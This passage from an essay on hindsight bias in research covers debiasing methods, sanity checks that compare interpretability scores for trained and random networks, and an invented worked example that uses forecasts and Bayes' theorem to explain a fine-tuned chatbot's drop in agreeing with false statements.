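Two related papers support the idea that the feeling of difficulty matters. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, people also showed more bias when they contracted their brow muscles while thinking about alternatives. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people listed 12 ways that a football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have gone differently. This increased their bias unless they blamed the difficulty of listing so many on their own lack of knowledge. Someone who can't think why a benchmark score might have fallen should consider that they may not know enough about fine-tuning.

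When imagining a different result, it is also better to keep the facts of the experiment fixed and ask how the same contracts could have lowered the score. An athlete who thinks "I would have won if I had trained harder" has also explained the defeat, and Roese and Vohs report that such thoughts increase hindsight bias. Similarly, "The score would have fallen if the contracts had contained no conditions" also explains why the score didn't fall.

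### Warnings and reversed findings

Warning people about hindsight bias seems to do very little. Yudkowsky's essay *Hindsight bias* describes a 1995 experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski about a city that took no precautions against a flood. The instructions said the city was negligent if the foreseeable chance of a flood was above 10%. Among people who did not know whether a flood had happened, 76% thought precautions were unnecessary and 24% did not. Among those who knew that one had happened, 57% judged the city negligent. In a third group, which also knew about the flood but was explicitly told to avoid hindsight bias, 56% did. This is one experiment, but it fits Fischhoff's finding that students could not ignore an outcome when he asked them to.

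Yudkowsky's *Hindsight Devalues Science* lets readers test their own hindsight. It repeats Lazarsfeld's five reversed findings about American soldiers, then suggests that the results might have been reversed a second time. Readers who take this seriously no longer know which version is true, and they can compare this uncertainty with how easily they explained the findings when they believed them.

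One check, which the essay implies but doesn't state, is to ask whether the opposite finding would have seemed just as obvious. The essay also cites a 1983 study in which Daphna Baratz showed students supposed findings, some true and some the opposite of the truth. One was that people spend a larger share of their income in prosperous times than in a recession. Students said they would have predicted the false findings as well as the true ones.

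People who already know a result can't answer this question fairly, since the reversed finding may seem absurd only because they know it is false. Commenters in a later discussion, *[SEQ RERUN] Hindsight Devalues Science*, suggested writing down predictions first and flipping a coin for each finding to decide whether to reverse it. A research group could do this with ten new papers, with one member preparing the list and the others saying which results were real. Someone who guessed every time would get at least six right 38% of the time, but at least eight only about 5% of the time.

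The question about reversed findings rests mostly on argument. Its closest experimental support comes from the studies of explaining the opposite outcome.

### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

A method that finds convincing explanations everywhere gives little reason to believe any one of them. Researchers can test for this by applying the method to a neural network with random weights. If the explanations are as convincing for the random network as for the trained one, the explanations of the trained network are poor evidence about what training produced.

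*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) popularized this test for image classifiers. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. A map that highlights a bird's beak and outline looks like evidence that the network recognizes birds by their shape.

Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, starting with the layers nearest the output. This destroys a network's ability to recognize birds, so the maps should change. Maps from the popular methods guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, while those from plain gradients and GradCAM did change. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorize. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits. The maps looked much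 like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a trained network.

The test can also fail a good method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, agree that a method for explaining a network must depend on the network. But if an image contains only a digit, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit, so their correct maps could look alike. Yona and Greenfeld therefore made pairs of pictures, such as an espresso beside a baboon, in which only one picture determined the correct label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both pictures for the random one. The paper's evidence is mainly example images, but it shows that researchers should test a method on cases where a trained and a random network ought to have different explanations.

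Researchers have since found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, which are used to study language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe a model's activations as combinations of a few "features" from a list of tens of thousands. A language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description of it, such as "legal terms". To test the description, a language model uses it to predict which other texts activate the feature. A high score on these predictions shows that the description is accurate, and many researchers have also taken it as evidence that the original model learned the feature.

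In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. The smallest trained models got noticeably better interpretability scores than their random copies, but the scores were often similar for the larger models.

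A control experiment by Heap and colleagues suggests why. When they represented each word by new random numbers every time it appeared, scores fell to about the level of guessing. An ordinary random network represents a word the same way each time, so a feature can correspond to that word even though the network has learned nothing about its meaning. Features in the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few words, while those in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. Training had therefore added something that the usual score missed.

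In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the autoencoder instead of the language model. An autoencoder represents each feature as a direction, and they kept these directions close to their random starting points. The resulting feature descriptions scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder and 0.5 for guessing. The constrained autoencoder was also about as good as the ordinary one for making targeted changes to what the language model says, such as moving Paris from France to Japan (0.73 against 0.72).

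This baseline was only partly random, because up to 36% of each direction, measured by squared length, could still come from training. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the score for targeted changes fell to about 0.6. One type of autoencoder also reproduced much less of the model's activity, with a score of 0.58 instead of 0.85. Learning the directions therefore helps with some tasks.

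Their other experiment is more direct because they created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they knew the right answers. All four kinds of autoencoder they tested reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three found only 7% to 9% of the features. They present this as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders and don't conclude that the method is worthless.

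*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in description scores to choices in the scoring procedure, so researchers should score the trained and random versions of a network in exactly the same way. The comparison should also fit the claim. Researchers can use a random network to test whether training produced a feature, but to test whether fine-tuning produced it, they should check the same model before fine-tuning.

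### One result, from forecast to score

An invented example shows how a reader and a research team can combine these checks. Some of the steps have experimental support, but none of the experiments on hindsight bias tested the whole sequence.

Suppose a team fine-tunes a chatbot on 5,000 peer reviews of scientific papers. It uses 500 prompts to measure how often the chatbot agrees with a user's false statement. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 40%. A reader of the team's paper stops before the new rate and writes a forecast:

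- 30% that the rate falls by more than five points (odds of 3 to 7)
- 50% that it changes by five points or less
- 20% that it rises by more than five points

The reader adds a reason: peer reviews contain no conversations with users, so they should have little effect on how the chatbot treats users. Robin Hanson, in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, called writing forecasts in advance the obvious solution to hindsight bias. Some experimental evidence supports adding reasons. In a 1988 study, Hell, Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people to estimate physical quantities, told them the correct answers and then asked them to recall their estimates. Their memories were less biased if they had given a reason for each estimate.

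The reader then learns that the rate fell to 28%. The reader had given a fall a 30% chance, so the squared error is 0.49, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

Even so, the result soon starts to seem natural. If the reader's odds double, as they roughly did for Fischhoff's students, an original estimate of 30% (odds of 3 to 7) rises to 46% (6 to 7). The next step is to explain why the opposite could have happened. Reviewers often begin with praise, so the chatbot might have become *more* agreeable. Reviewers also accept most of what a paper says, so the chatbot could have learned to accept most of what users say. Two such reasons might lower the estimate to 40%. Explaining the opposite is the best-tested step, but the reader still needs the note to know that the original estimate was 30%.

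Next, the reader lists rival explanations and estimates how likely each one is:

- **Criticism (50%).** The reviews taught the chatbot to look for faults.
- **Erosion (30%).** Fine-tuning on almost any documents weakens a chatbot's habit of pleasing users.
- **Scoring (20%).** The chatbot now hedges more, so the program that grades its answers misses some of its agreement.

Luck in the choice of prompts is an unlikely explanation for the 12-point drop, which is about four times the typical sampling error. The experiment with diagnoses gives some indirect support for looking for different causes of the same outcome, although the specialists in it explained different outcomes. The percentages are personal judgments. Suppose the paper also shows a feature in the fine-tuned model that a language model has described as "criticism". If researchers find an equally strong one in the original model,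 the feature is no reason to raise the 50%.

The reader now needs a control experiment for which the explanations predict different results. Peer reviews usually begin with a neutral summary of the paper. The team could fine-tune three fresh copies of the chatbot on these summaries alone, using enough of them to match the original number of words. Before the run, the reader decides to count the result as a drop if the average falls by at least six points, half the original drop. The reader then estimates how likely a drop is under each explanation and works out what to believe if it occurs and if it doesn't.

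| Explanation | Probability now | Chance of a fall if it is right | Probability after a fall | Probability after no fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism | 50% | 10% | 12.5% | 75% |
| Erosion | 30% | 90% | 67.5% | 5% |
| Scoring | 20% | 40% | 20% | 20% |

The forecast for the control follows from the first two columns of numbers:

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.40

The last two columns come from Bayes' theorem. For example, the probability of the criticism explanation after a fall is 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.40 = 0.125. The case for this step is logical rather than experimental. If a fall had been equally likely under all three explanations, the result could not have helped to choose between them, and the team would not have needed to run the experiment. Writing the last two columns in advance also makes it harder to decide afterwards that the criticism explanation had implied a fall all along.

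The team runs the control, and the three copies agree with false statements 29%, 31% and 33% of the time, for an average of 31%, a fall of nine points. Erosion is now the leading explanation, and the probability of the criticism explanation has dropped from 50% to 12.5%. The other three points of the original drop could be due to the criticism in the reviews or to luck, since the team trained only one copy on the full reviews. The scoring explanation still has a probability of 20%, and someone could test it by grading 100 answers by hand.

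The forecast of 40% for a fall has a squared error of 0.36. Both of the reader's forecasts therefore scored worse than a forecast of 50% would have, although two forecasts are too few to judge anyone's skill. A reader who can't train models can still do everything except run the control. Until somebody else runs it, that reader should keep the probability of the criticism explanation at 50%, however convincing it has come to sound.
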